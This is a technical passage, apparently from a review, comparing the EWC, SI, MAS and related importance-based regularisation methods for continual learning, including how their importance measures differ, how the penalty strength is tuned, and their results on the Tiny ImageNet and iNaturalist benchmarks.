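Aljundi and colleagues used the same sequence to test the surveillance-camera idea. They assumed that the network saw only one kind of flower between tasks, the Krishna Kamal, and computed importance from images of that class alone. By the end, accuracy had fallen by 2 points on the Krishna Kamal and by 8 points on the flower task as a whole. Accuracy on the house numbers rose from 69 to 84 per cent, because the penalty now held fewer parameters in place. Two other flower classes gave similar results.

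So the choice of inputs controls what the network keeps, and protecting less leaves more room for later tasks. But skills that those inputs don't exercise are left unprotected, including any needed only when the camera moves to a new position.

The effect should be weaker when the protected and unprotected inputs rely on the same parameters. In another experiment, on images of people and objects, Aljundi and colleagues randomly divided the first task's test images into two groups by content. After the network learned a second task, it scored 0.472 on the first group, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the importances came from that group and 0.451 when they came from the other. The difference was in the expected direction, but most of the protection carried over between the groups.

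### Learning facts, and a later test on speech

That further experiment is part of a harder test, in which the tasks share every layer, including the last. The network learns 186 facts, such as "person eating pizza", from 28,624 images. It converts each image into three vectors, for the subject, the predicate and the object, and training moves these close to the vectors for the corresponding words. Aljundi and colleagues divided the facts at random into four tasks and scored the network, again from 0 to 1, on how well it retrieved the images belonging to each fact.

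Over the whole dataset, MAS scored 0.29, SI 0.25 and fine-tuning 0.18. On two other random divisions, MAS led SI by 0.04 and 0.03. Computing importance on the unlabelled test images as well as the training images raised the MAS score to 0.30. MAS leads more clearly here than on the image-classification pairs, but the comparison leaves out EWC.

In another version, the four tasks grouped facts by meaning, and MAS computed importance only from seven facts about people playing sports. After the fourth task, MAS scored 0.50 on those facts, while SI and fine-tuning scored close to 0.20. The gap is mostly due to the extra information MAS received about which facts mattered, which SI had no way to use.

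A recent test on speech recognition is less favourable to MAS. *A Study on Regularization-Based Continual Learning Methods for Indic ASR* (T and Nirmala, 2025) trained a model pretrained on Hindi on eight more Indian languages in turn, with 3,000 recordings each. The model has two decoders, which turn its internal signals into text. With one decoder, LwF made the fewest word errors on average, followed by EWC, MAS and fine-tuning, though the gaps narrowed as languages were added. With the other, EWC made the fewest errors but also forgot the most. On noisy recordings, MAS and LwF retained earlier languages better than EWC. The model forgot less with the weaker of two MAS penalties than with the stronger one, the opposite of the intended effect, so some of these differences may be noise.

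## How far the three importance measures differ

EWC scores a parameter by the curvature of the loss, SI by its share of the fall in loss, and MAS by its effect on the output. In *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, Benzing (2022) argues that the three methods largely protect the same parameters despite these different definitions, because SI and MAS both approximate the square root of the Fisher information. Liu and Chang argue instead that the measures fail in different ways, with EWC protecting too little and MAS protecting parameters that do not matter.

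### The noise in SI's score

Training estimates the gradient from a minibatch, a small random set of images. For one parameter, the minibatch gradient is g + σ, where g is the gradient over the whole training set and σ is noise that averages to zero. In theory, SI multiplies each change in the parameter by g. Computing g at every step would take too long, so the code uses g + σ, the same noisy gradient that produced the change.

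Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the parameter changes by −η(g + σ). The credit for that step should be

ηg(g + σ), which averages ηg²

but SI records

η(g + σ)², which averages η(g² + Var(σ))

When noise pushes a parameter the wrong way, it also flips the sign of the gradient that SI multiplies by the parameter's change, so SI still credits the parameter for that step. Each step therefore adds about η·Var(σ) of credit that does not correspond to any fall in the loss.

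Benzing removed this bias by estimating the gradient from a second, independent minibatch, while still using the original one for the update. On permuted MNIST, the bias was five to six times as large as the rest of the score. The unbiased version tracked the fall in loss much better but was worse at preventing forgetting. On Split CIFAR, the sequence of CIFAR-10 and five CIFAR-100 tasks, its accuracy was 72.5 per cent, against 74.4 for ordinary SI. A score made only of the bias, which the original theory implies should be useless, reached 75.1.

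SI therefore benefits from its error. The unbiased score, which leaves out the noise, still has some value, since it came within 0.6 points of EWC.

### Why the noise is useful

The empirical Fisher of a parameter is the average of its squared gradients over individual images, which equals the square of the average gradient plus the variance. Late in training the average gradient is small, so the variance between images makes up nearly all of the empirical Fisher. The gradient noise in a minibatch of b images has this variance divided by b. SI's bias is therefore a scaled estimate of the quantity that EWC is designed to measure.

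Under plain gradient descent, SI's credits add up to something like the Fisher information. Most SI experiments use Adam, which divides each step by √v, where v is a running average of the parameter's squared gradient. The credit for a step is then roughly the squared minibatch gradient divided by √v, which averages about v/√v = √v. Because v approximates the Fisher information up to a constant, SI with Adam approximates the square root of the Fisher information, also up to a constant.

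This argument does not account for changes in v during training, so Benzing checked it by comparing SI's importances with √v. The correlation was almost 1 on permuted MNIST and about 0.9 on the first Split CIFAR task. It was lower on later Split CIFAR tasks, where a strong penalty also influences Adam's steps. With the penalty switched off, the correlation returned to nearly 1.

Changing λ cannot compensate for the square root, because λ scales the importance of every parameter equally. If two parameters have Fisher values of 1 and 0.0001, EWC holds the first 10,000 times more stiffly than the second, while SI holds it only 100 times more stiffly. Benzing offers a theoretical argument for the square root when the position of the optimum is uncertain, but adds that the experiments fall outside the range where the argument applies.

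Peire, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Affect and Effect*, train networks to classify emotions from recordings of brain activity, in which muscle movements and other artefacts make gradients vary for reasons unrelated to the task. They warn that squaring makes both EWC and SI count this variation as importance, and they expect MAS to be less affected because it averages absolute values. How much gradients vary between examples is a good guide to importance only when the variation comes from the task.

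### Large batches and second-order synapses

If SI depends on gradient noise, larger batches should harm it, because they reduce that noise. Suppose a parameter's average gradient is 0.025 and its gradient varies between images with a standard deviation of 1. The squared average is 0.000625. With 256 images per batch, the noise variance is 1/256 ≈ 0.0039, about six times the squared average. With 2,048 images it is 0.00049, which is less than the squared average, so noise no longer makes up most of SI's score.

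Benzing predicted this loss and then measured it. Raising the batch size from 256 to 2,048 cut SI's accuracy from 74.4 to 70.0 per cent on Split CIFAR and from 97.2 to 96.2 per cent on permuted MNIST. The CIFAR-100 tasks have only 5,000 images each, so one pass at the larger batch size gave two updates, and Benzing compensated by training for ten times as many passes.

The proposed repair, second-order synapses (SOS), drops the path credit and uses √v directly as the importance. For large batches, it squares the difference between the gradients of two independent minibatches, which cancels the average gradient g and leaves only the noise. SOS reached 74.4 per cent on Split CIFAR with the large batches, the same as SI with small ones. This version needs two gradients per step, but splitting the batch in half would avoid the extra work. *Fishers for Free* supports the underlying idea. In its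 three task-incremental tests, Adam's running average, without the square root, did slightly better in EWC than the Fisher information.

### MAS and confident predictions

Benzing analyses MAS by treating the network's probabilities as its output. When the network is confident, one probability p₀ is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so the squared norm of the output is about p₀². The gradient of p₀² is 2p₀ times the gradient of p₀, which equals 2p₀² times the gradient of log p₀. Since p₀ is near 1 for almost every image, 2p₀² is nearly constant. MAS importance is therefore roughly proportional to the average absolute gradient of log p₀, whereas EWC averages squared gradients of log-probabilities.

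If a parameter's gradients follow a normal distribution centred near zero, their average absolute value is 0.80 times the square root of their average square, whatever their spread. MAS is then proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. This relationship weakens when gradients are concentrated in a few images. A parameter with a gradient of 0.1 on every image scores 0.1 by both the square root of the average square and the average absolute value. A parameter with a gradient of 1 on one image in 100 and zero on the others also scores 0.1 by the first measure, but 0.01 by the second.

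In practice, MAS correlated closely with the square root of the Fisher information, at around 0.9 on permuted MNIST and about 1 on every Split CIFAR task. The logit-based version of MAS gave similar results, with slightly weaker correlations on permuted MNIST.

### Similar accuracy after separate tuning

The table gives Benzing's average accuracies in per cent, with batches of 256 and a separate search for each method's penalty strength.

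| Importance | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| EWC (Fisher) | 97.1 | 73.1 |
| Square root of Fisher | 97.1 | 73.5 |
| MAS | 97.3 | 73.7 |
| SI | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| SI, bias only | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| SI, unbiased | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| SOS | 97.3 | 74.1 |

The accuracies of EWC, SI and MAS differ by at most 1.3 percentage points on Split CIFAR and 0.2 on permuted MNIST. Their importance scores have very different scales, so the best regularisation strength on Split CIFAR was 5 for SI and 50,000 for EWC. Not every importance measure does this well on permuted MNIST. For example, when Benzing gave every parameter the same importance, accuracy was only 88 per cent.

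*Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* (Aryal, 2026) also compared the three methods with separately tuned strengths. On 20 permuted MNIST tasks, EWC reached 82.1 per cent, SI 82.3 and MAS 81.7. On ten task-incremental CIFAR-100 tasks, EWC reached 57.1 per cent, SI 55.0 and MAS 56.5, with a spread of about one point across five runs of each.

The measures differ more in how many images they need. When Aryal estimated EWC's importances from 1,000 images per task instead of 10, accuracy on permuted MNIST rose from 61.7 to 83.2 per cent. MAS gained only about half a point for each tenfold increase. EWC's squaring of gradients probably explains part of this, since a single large gradient affects an average of squares more than the average of absolute values that MAS uses. Rare draws of unlikely labels also add noise to EWC's estimates.

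Aryal then moved every importance a quarter of the way towards the average of its group of parameters. This raised EWC's accuracy by 19.6 points with 10 images but did not help with 1,000, as expected if it was correcting random error. MAS still gained about one point with 1,000 images, which Aryal attributes to a bias in the MAS score. Aryal also proposes, but did not test, a related rule that raises each importance to a power below one. A power of one half gives the square root of the Fisher information, so the square root may help by damping unreliable large values.

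### Vanishing importance and redundant protection

Liu and Chang start from the last layer, where the formulas are simple. The logit of class k is z_k = Σ_j w_kj h_j, where h_j is the activity of unit j in the layer below and w_kj is the weight connecting them. The gradient of the loss for a logit is p_k − y_k, the predicted probability minus the label, so for the weight it is (p_k − y_k)h_j. Averaged over images, the importances are

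EWC (empirical Fisher): (p_k − y_k)² h_j²

MAS (logits): 2|z_k h_j|

When a network gives the correct class a probability near 1, the difference p_k − y_k between predicted probability and label is near zero for every class, so EWC assigns almost no importance even to weights that the correct answer depends on. MAS avoids this because the logits remain large. But MAS also assigns high importance to weights that affect a large negative logit, although changing that logit slightly barely affects the probabilities. Liu and Chang call this redundant protection.

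An image whose logits for three classes are 6, 0 and −8 shows both effects. The table gives the factor that multiplies h_j² for EWC and the remedy described below, and |h_j| for MAS, so values can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

| Class | Logit | Probability | EWC | MAS | Logits reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 0.9975 | 0.000006 | 12 | 1.000 |
| Second | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.000006 | 0 | 0.0000001 |
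| Third | −8 | 0.0000008 | under 10⁻¹² | 16 | 0.999 |

MAS protects the third class most, although its probability is less than one in a million.

The remedy, logits reversal, changes the sign of every logit before computing the loss whose gradients EWC squares. The correct class, which had the highest logit, now has the lowest and a probability near zero. This makes the gradient for its weights large, so their importance is large too. Training still uses the ordinary logits.

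Liu and Chang expect the reversed probabilities of the wrong classes to stay small, but these must add up to almost 1 when that of the correct class is close to 0. In the example, the third class has a reversed probability of almost 1 and gets as much importance as the correct class, which is the fault they find in MAS. The remedy works better when there are many wrong classes with similar logits. With nine, each has a reversed probability of about 0.11, and squaring reduces its factor to 0.012.

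In measurements on CIFAR-100 images of one class, the weights of the correct output had a total importance of 0.219 under EWC, 25.5 under MAS and 41.4 under logits reversal. Among the four wrong classes listed, the highest total was 0.136 under EWC, 18.1 under MAS and 11.1 under logits reversal. Logits reversal picks out the correct class most clearly, but its largest difference from EWC is in scale, with a total for the correct class about 190 times as high.

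### Class-incremental results

Liu and Chang compared the methods in class-incremental learning without storing old images. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with stochastic gradient descent and ran each experiment three times. Some sequences divided the classes equally, while others began with 50 classes and added the rest in smaller groups. The table shows percentage accuracy over all classes after the last task.

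| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 equal tasks | CIFAR-100, 50 classes, then 5 tasks | ImageNet-Subset, 50 classes, then 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 10.6 | 14.6 | 5.8 |
| Online EWC | 17.5 | 29.7 | 16.1 |
| SI | 9.9 | 19.3 | 4.8 |
| MAS | 23.4 | 35.4 | 13.7 |
| EWC with logits reversal | 29.4 | 50.2 | 58.9 |

All these methods perform poorly without the task label, but the gaps between them are far larger than in Benzing's results. EWC's score of 10.6 per cent on ten equal tasks is about what a network would get if it recognised only the last ten classes, so its penalty seems to have had almost no effect.

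Logits reversal also helped a pretrained network that learned four sets of questions about images in sequence. Average accuracy at the end was 52.6 per cent, against 43.0 per cent for ordinary EWC. Both versions learned the final set equally well, so the gain in retention did not reduce new learning, although a stronger EWC penalty might have achieved some of that gain too.

### Riemannian Walk

Chaudhry and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that the empirical Fisher is nearly zero at a minimum and so gives negligible protection. Their method, Riemannian Walk (RWalk), adds a score from the training path to the Fisher information. It has three main parts:

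1. A running average over training batches supplies the Fisher value, which avoids a separate pass over the data after each task.
2. The path score divides a parameter's credit by ½F_iΔ_i² plus a small constant, where Δ_i is its movement over a few steps. SI divides by the squared distance alone. The new denominator approximates how much the movement changed the network's predictions, so the score measures the fall in loss per unit of change in the predictions.
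3. RWalk rescales both scores to lie between 0 and 1 and adds them. After each task, it averages the old path score with the new one, which keeps the total from growing and gives recent tasks more weight.

On ten CIFAR-100 tasks with a separate head for each, RWalk reached 74.2 per cent, SI 73.2 and EWC 72.8, against 44.4 for fine-tuning. RWalk forgot slightly more than SI and EWC but learned new tasks better. On Split MNIST with separate heads, all three reached 99.3 per cent. RWalk's advantage was larger in the class-incremental version with a few stored images per class, where it reached 82.5 per cent against 79.7 for EWC and 78.7 for SI. RWalk was also less sensitive to λ because of the rescaling. Raising λ from 0.1 to 10,000 in that test changed its accuracy by one point and did not change its forgetting.

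It is less clear that the path score adds the right information. For a single step of plain gradient descent, the credit is η(g + σ)² and the denominator is ½F_iη²(g + σ)². If the small constant added to the denominator is negligible, the score is the ratio of the two, 2/(ηF_i), which is highest for parameters with the lowest Fisher values. Chaudhry and colleagues used Adam and measured movement over 10 or 50 steps, so their scores may not follow this formula, but the size of the constant probably matters a lot.

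### Why both findings can hold

The experiments behind the two positions differ in almost every respect that affects importance:

| | Benzing | Liu and Chang |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | domain- and task-incremental | class-incremental |
| Network | fully connected or small convolutional | ResNet-18 |
| Optimiser | Adam, constant learning rate | gradient descent with momentum, falling learning rate |
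| Fisher information | exact, on 500 or 1,000 images | true labels, squared by batch |
| MAS output | probabilities, with logits as a check | logits |
| Penalty strength | separate search for each method | range reported for logits reversal only |

The penalty strength may explain much of EWC's poor showing. Liu and Chang report that logits reversal did best with λ at 10,000 to 20,000, out of a range from 1,000 to 50,000. EWC's scores in the last layer were about 190 times smaller, so it would need a λ in the millions to apply a similar penalty. Chaudhry and colleagues used 3 million for EWC on the same division of CIFAR-100 into ten tasks, without the task label or stored images. EWC reached 23.1 per cent and SI 22.8, against 10.2 for fine-tuning. Their network was smaller and their Fisher information was a running average, so this is not a direct test, but the results show that EWC and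 SI can perform about equally well in this scenario.

The optimiser matters most for SI, because SI's link to the square root of the Fisher information depends on Adam's division by √v. Benzing suggests that SI may do poorly in some comparisons because they use ordinary gradient descent with a falling learning rate. SI's low scores in Liu and Chang's experiments fit this explanation.

The scenario can also hide errors in the last layer's importances. In a multi-head network, later tasks do not train the old heads, so errors in their importances do no harm there. In class-incremental learning, later training can change the output weights of old classes if the loss covers all classes. Errors in the last layer can also reach earlier layers, whose gradients contain the same factors.

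After λ is tuned, the empirical Fisher is still weighted towards images that the network found hard. The square root in SI and MAS reduces this imbalance, so both differ from EWC even when the final accuracies agree.

A decisive comparison would run EWC with the exact Fisher information, with the batched Fisher and with the square root of the Fisher, along with both versions of MAS and logits reversal, on the same ResNet-18, with and without the task label. Each method would need its own search for λ across many orders of magnitude. If EWC with the exact Fisher matched logits reversal, the vanishing would be mainly a problem of scale. If it stayed well behind even at its best λ, the gap would come from differences in which parameters the two methods protect.

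## Setting the penalty strength, and the Tiny ImageNet comparison

Published values of λ range from 0.001 for one version of MAS to 3 million for one use of EWC. The right value depends on the network, the tasks and the code that computes the importances, so researchers can't simply look it up. It is also hard to tune, because λ is meant to protect accuracy on old tasks, and the data from those tasks are gone by the time it takes effect.

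### Why a grid search breaks the rules

In most papers, researchers choose λ by grid search. They train the network on the whole task sequence once with each candidate value, then keep the λ that gives the highest average accuracy on held-out images from all the tasks. On Split MNIST, the λ for training on 2s and 3s then depends on held-out images of 0s and 1s, which should no longer be available, and of 8s and 9s, which have not arrived yet.

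*Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) makes this objection but still runs grid searches for the competing methods, to give them the best possible chance. This is fair to those methods, but the resulting scores only measure how well a method can perform when the best λ is already known.

The amount of computation is also a problem. Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* that it grows with the number of tasks times the number of candidate settings. Ten tasks and eight values of λ need 80 rounds of training. One could instead keep eight networks, one for each value of λ, update all of them on each task and pick one at the end. This needs only one pass over the sequence of tasks, but the choice still requires held-out data from every task, and until then nobody knows which network to use.

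*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Generalization Performance in Continual Ridge Regression* (2025) studies the same difficulty in a simpler model, linear regression on a sequence of tasks with a separate penalty strength for each. Finding the theoretically best strengths requires knowing the error on every task, including future ones. Choosing each strength to minimise the average error on the tasks seen so far avoids the need for future data but still requires old data. Cross-validation, the usual way to estimate such errors, may be invalid here.

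Grid search also makes methods look better than they are. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) tuned each method on one sequence of tasks and scored it on a different one. In more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods did worse than their published results. All of these experiments were class-incremental, so they don't measure how much tuning has inflated the scores of EWC, SI and MAS when the methods are given a task label.

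### Halving the penalty until the new task fits

De Lange and colleagues propose a search that uses only the new task's data. It runs as follows for each new task:

1. Copy the current network and fine-tune the copy on the new task without a penalty. Repeat this for each learning rate on a short list. Record the best accuracy on held-out images from the new task, A*, and the learning rate that achieved it.
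2. Return to the current network and train it on the new task with that learning rate and a strong penalty.
3. Measure its accuracy on the same held-out images. If it is at least (1 − p)A*, accept the network.
4. Otherwise multiply λ by a factor α, go back to the network as it was before the new task, and train again.
5. Carry the accepted λ over to the next task.

The Tiny ImageNet comparison uses p = 0.2 and α = 0.5. The penalty strength starts at 400 for EWC and SI and at 3 for MAS, in each case double the highest value at which earlier searches had ended. The tolerance p is a proportion, so if fine-tuning reaches 50 per cent accuracy, the pass mark is 40 per cent, not 30.

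In this invented example, a network has learned three tasks with MAS, and a fourth arrives. Fine-tuned copies reach accuracies of 44, 48, 50, 47 and 39 per cent at learning rates of 0.01, 0.005, 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0001. The best accuracy is 50 per cent, at a learning rate of 0.001, so the pass mark is 40 per cent. The table shows what happens as λ falls. Whoever runs the search sees only the first three columns.

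| λ | New task (%) | Result | Old tasks, mean (%) | All four tasks, mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | fails | 47 | 43.0 |
| 1.5 | 37 | fails | 46 | 43.8 |
| 0.75 | 42 | passes | 43 | 42.8 |
| 0.375 | 46 | not tried | 35 | 37.8 |

The search stops at λ = 0.75 after eight training runs, five of them without a penalty. A grid search with access to the old data would have chosen 1.5 and scored a point higher. The loss is small here only by luck. If accuracy on the old tasks had collapsed to 20 per cent at λ = 0.75, the search would still have accepted that value, because the tolerance p sets how much accuracy the new task may lose and nothing limits the loss on the old tasks.

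The search can also end with a weaker penalty than the network needs. It only lowers λ, so if the starting value is too low for a particular network, the first attempt passes and λ stays too low. One difficult task can halve λ for every later task. The procedure halves λ whether an attempt fails because the penalty restricts the network too much or because a large penalty makes training diverge. Finally, a high learning rate moves the network further from its anchor, but the procedure chooses the rate only for its effect on the new task.

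### Other ways to tune without old data

Lee and colleagues also consider tuning on the first task alone. With eight settings and ten tasks, this needs 17 rounds of training instead of 80, and it uses only data available at the start. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) and *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) both use this method. But it cannot set λ for EWC, SI or MAS, because there is no penalty during the first task and every λ therefore gives the same accuracy. Learning anything about λ from the first task would require splitting it into smaller tasks.

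*Online Continual Graph Learning* (2025) avoids this problem by tuning on the first few tasks. On one of its sequences, EWC still finished with an average accuracy of 4.8 per cent and MAS with 3.4, against 58.6 for joint training. EWC lost 78 points per task, so the λ tuned on the early tasks gave almost no protection against forgetting. LwF, which penalises changes in outputs, also finished at 4.8, so the experimental setting probably reduced accuracy more than the choice of λ did.

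A third option is to reserve some tasks for tuning. *Combining Statistical Features and Deep Encodings for Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Time Series Classification* (2026) describes a benchmark that reserves three tasks of two classes each, and the final model never learns those six classes. The paper itself instead uses the same settings for every dataset. This would be risky for a parameter penalty, because the best λ can differ by orders of magnitude between datasets.

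De Lange and colleagues tune on each new task as it arrives, which takes about as much computation as a grid search but needs no old data. *Class-incremental learning* reuses their procedure, including the 80 per cent pass mark and the halving. Suresh, Nkisi-Orji and Wiratunga (2026), in *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning*, adapt it to text classification without task labels and raise the pass mark to 90 or 95 per cent.

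They also get more out of the fine-tuned copy. Besides providing a reference accuracy, it provides MAS importances for the new task, which they combine with the old ones:

relative importance = old importance / (old importance + new importance)

A parameter with an old importance of 3 and a new importance of 1 scores 0.75, and one with the values reversed scores 0.25. The method strengthens the penalty on parameters that score above a cut-off and weakens it on those below, even if they mattered a good deal to old tasks. On six sets of counselling conversations about different topics, this reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 50.5, against 54.7 for joint training and 45.3 for training without any protection. An earlier method, which combines MAS with a second penalty pulling the network towards a fine-tuned copy, reached 43.9 with its strengths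 tuned in the same way, so a penalty can be worse than no penalty. On five class-incremental tasks of sorting requests to a home assistant, the relative version scored 34.2 against the earlier method's 31.2, but the scores varied by 6 to 7 points between task orders.

### Ten tasks from Tiny ImageNet

De Lange and colleagues used their procedure to compare eleven continual learning methods in the task-incremental scenario. Their main benchmark was Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of everyday images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. They divided the classes at random into ten tasks of 20, with 8,000 training images per task. Each task had its own head, so random guessing scores 5 per cent. The base network had six convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. They trained it from scratch for up to 70 passes, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and lowering the learning rate whenever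 progress stalled.

The comparison includes two strong competitors from other families. PackNet, a parameter isolation method, trains on a task, keeps the largest weights, retrains only those and then freezes them, leaving the rest for later tasks. iCaRL, a replay method, here stores 4,500 images, which take up about as much memory as the base network.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
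|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 21.3 | 26.9 |
| SI | 33.9 | 15.8 |
| LwF | 41.9 | 3.1 |
| EWC | 42.4 | 7.5 |
| MAS | 46.9 | 1.6 |
| iCaRL | 47.3 | −1.1 |
| PackNet | 49.1 | 0 |
| Joint training | 55.7 | – |

The survey reports PackNet's accuracy as both 49.1 and 47.7, but PackNet leads with either figure. MAS closes about three quarters of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training, EWC about 60 per cent and SI a little over a third. MAS comes within half a point of a method that stores thousands of old images.

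Nearly all of the difference between the three penalties comes from forgetting. If we add the points each method lost back to its final average, all three scored between 48 and 50 per cent on the tasks when they were new, slightly more than fine-tuning. They were allowed to score up to 20 per cent below fine-tuning on new tasks, so SI in particular could have had a much stronger penalty within that limit.

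De Lange and colleagues found in earlier grid searches that MAS was much less sensitive to its settings than EWC or SI, and they attribute its lead to this robustness. That seems right, but it means the ranking reflects how well each method suits this search as well as how good its importances are. The optimiser also put SI at a disadvantage, because SI's score approximates the square root of the Fisher information only under Adam. For EWC, the survey describes the empirical Fisher, which shrinks as the network fits its training images. De Lange and colleagues argue that their procedure compensates for this because λ starts very high. However, a starting value of 400 may be too low, since Benzing's best value for EWC on Split CIFAR was 50,000, though with a different version of the Fisher information.

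In their timings, the penalty methods EWC, SI and MAS took 11 to 16 per cent longer to train than the fastest method, while the replay methods iCaRL and GEM took more than five times and more than ten times as long, respectively. But the timing runs tried only one value in each search. In real use, the fine-tuned copies and any repeat attempts at a lower λ add training time for each task.

### Network size

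The methods ranked differently on the same ten tasks with three other networks. The small network has fewer units per layer than the base network, the wide one has more, and the deep one has 20 convolutional layers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Parameters | Fine-tuning | SI | EWC | MAS | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.6 million | 16.3 | 23.9 | 45.1 | 40.6 | 57.0 |
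| Base | 3.5 million | 21.3 | 33.9 | 42.4 | 46.9 | 55.7 |
| Wide | 9.0 million | 25.3 | 33.9 | 31.1 | 45.1 | 57.3 |
| Deep | 6.6 million | 20.8 | 24.5 | 29.1 | 33.6 | 51.0 |

EWC is the best of the three on the small network, where it forgot 0.9 points per task, and the worst on the wide one, where it forgot 17.1. We would expect the opposite from Kirkpatrick and colleagues' argument for EWC, since a larger network should have more room for both old and new tasks.

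The empirical Fisher may explain this, since a wide network can fit 8,000 images almost perfectly, and its importances then shrink. With λ capped at 400, little penalty remains. EWC on the wide network learned each new task about as well as fine-tuning did, which is consistent with too weak a penalty. De Lange and colleagues didn't test this explanation, which would take a run with a higher starting λ.

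MAS had the opposite problem on the small network. It forgot only 0.8 points, but its accuracy on new tasks was about 5 points below EWC's, so its penalty was probably too strong. The search would not have corrected this, because it keeps λ unchanged when the network passes the 80 per cent mark.

Every method did badly on the deep network. Joint training also lost several points on it, so the architecture is partly responsible. De Lange and colleagues recommend adding width rather than depth. When a wide and a deep network had about the same number of parameters in their convolutional layers, the wide one scored about 10 points higher on average across all methods.

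### Dropout and weight decay

The base network overfitted. With SI, it classified 98 per cent of each new task's training images correctly but only 50 per cent of the held-out ones. Dropout on the last layers cut the training accuracy to 75 per cent and raised the held-out accuracy to 54 per cent. It also raised SI's average accuracy at the end of the sequence from 33.9 to 43.2 per cent, which was higher than EWC's accuracy without dropout.

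De Lange and colleagues attribute this to SI computing importance along the training path, which overfitting distorts. EWC and MAS compute importance after training and can also use held-out images. This explains only part of the gain, because about half of the rise in SI's final average came from learning each task better in the first place. Dropout also raised fine-tuning from 21.3 to 29.2 per cent and joint training from 55.7 to 61.4 per cent, so SI's gap to joint training shrank only from 22 points to 18.

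EWC and MAS gained less, and sometimes did worse. Dropout spreads a task over more parameters, which leaves fewer that a later task can change freely. EWC benefited from dropout only on the wide and deep networks. On the small network, both methods did best with neither dropout nor weight decay.

Weight decay interferes more directly, because it pulls every parameter towards zero while the penalty pulls it towards its anchor. With a decay strength of μ and no pull from the new task, a parameter settles at

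θ_i = θ*_i · λΩ_i / (λΩ_i + μ)

De Lange and colleagues used μ = 0.0001. At this value, a parameter with λΩ_i = 1 stays within 0.01 per cent of its anchor, while one with λΩ_i = 0.001 shrinks by 9 per cent. The damage therefore falls on parameters of moderate importance, which the old tasks still use but the penalty constrains only weakly.

Across all the networks, orders and forms of regularisation, the best result was 49.0 per cent for MAS, 45.1 for EWC, 43.7 for SI and 56.0 for PackNet. The survey's closing summary uses these figures. They indicate what each method can reach, but choosing the best configuration after seeing the final scores is itself a search over the whole sequence.

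### Task order

De Lange and colleagues also rearranged the ten tasks by difficulty, which they judged from the accuracy that their four networks reached on each. Their summary says that order has an insignificant effect. For the overall picture this is fair, since PackNet and iCaRL stayed at the top in all three orders, with MAS and LwF behind them. For EWC, SI and MAS it is hard to accept. These are their average accuracies in per cent:

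| Network | Order | SI | EWC | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | random | 23.9 | 45.1 | 40.6 |
| Small | easy to hard | 36.0 | 40.2 | 44.3 |
| Small | hard to easy | 40.4 | 41.6 | 40.9 |
| Base | random | 33.9 | 42.4 | 46.9 |
| Base | easy to hard | 33.4 | 34.1 | 44.0 |
| Base | hard to easy | 40.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 |

On the base network, the gap between the best and worst of the three methods is 13 points in random order and about 1 point with the hard tasks first. On the small network, SI's score varies by more than 16 points, and the survey describes SI as the method most affected by task order. The survey reports one score per combination and no spread, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but the larger swings are unlikely to be noise alone.

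De Lange and colleagues expected a network to learn better from easy tasks to hard ones, as people often do, but SI and EWC did better in the reverse order. With the hard tasks first on the base network, SI's forgetting was 2.6 points instead of 15.8. The search for λ may have contributed. A halved λ carries over to later tasks, so if the early tasks pass the threshold, all the later ones get a stronger penalty.

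MAS is the most consistent of the three methods, leading in 10 of the 12 combinations of network and task order. EWC led in the other two, both on the small network. More recent work accounts for the effect of order by averaging over several orders. For example, *No Forgetting Learning* reports means over ten.

### Forty tasks, then house numbers

A longer version of the benchmark divided Tiny ImageNet into 40 tasks of five classes each. MAS scored 60.4 per cent, compared with 64.0 for LwF, 67.5 for PackNet, 79.4 for joint training and 24.2 for fine-tuning. De Lange and colleagues then added a very different task, reading digits in photographs of house numbers.

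MAS started this task with λ = 1.5, which failed the pass mark. At 0.75 it passed, with 88.4 per cent accuracy on the digits, but its average over all 41 tasks fell to 35.9 per cent. Fine-tuning reached 93.7 per cent on the digits, so the pass mark was around 75, and a single halving had overshot it by about 13 points. A decay factor closer to 1 would probably have preserved more accuracy on the old tasks but required more training runs. As in the invented example, the procedure could not detect how much accuracy the halving lost on the old tasks.

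PackNet had the opposite problem. With no free weights left, it reached only 26.6 per cent on the digits, but it still averaged 66.5 per cent over all the tasks. LwF avoided both problems, matching MAS on the digits with 88.5 per cent and averaging 61.2 per cent over all the tasks, about 5 points below PackNet.

### Wildlife photographs and eight datasets

Tiny ImageNet's tasks are all the same size and similar in kind. De Lange and colleagues also tested two less uniform sequences, using an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet. One divides iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, into ten tasks by group, such as birds, fungi and reptiles. These tasks have between 5 and 314 classes and between about 650 and 66,000 training images. The other is the eight-dataset sequence, from flowers to house numbers, on which Aljundi and colleagues had tested MAS. The table gives each method's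 best average accuracy in per cent, which for iNaturalist is the best of three task orders.

| Method | iNaturalist | Eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| LwF | 48.0 | 30.6 |
| SI | 51.8 | 43.4 |
| EWC | 54.0 | 42.0 |
| MAS | 54.6 | 45.7 |
| PackNet | 60.6 | 64.9 |

On iNaturalist, fine-tuning scored between 44.1 and 48.3 per cent depending on the task order, and joint training scored 63.9 per cent. MAS closes about 40 per cent of the gap between the best fine-tuning result and joint training, EWC slightly less and SI about a fifth. The corresponding figures for the base network on Tiny ImageNet are 74, 61 and 37 per cent. All three penalties therefore close less of the gap on iNaturalist, and the differences between them are smaller. PackNet closes about four fifths of the gap in both cases.

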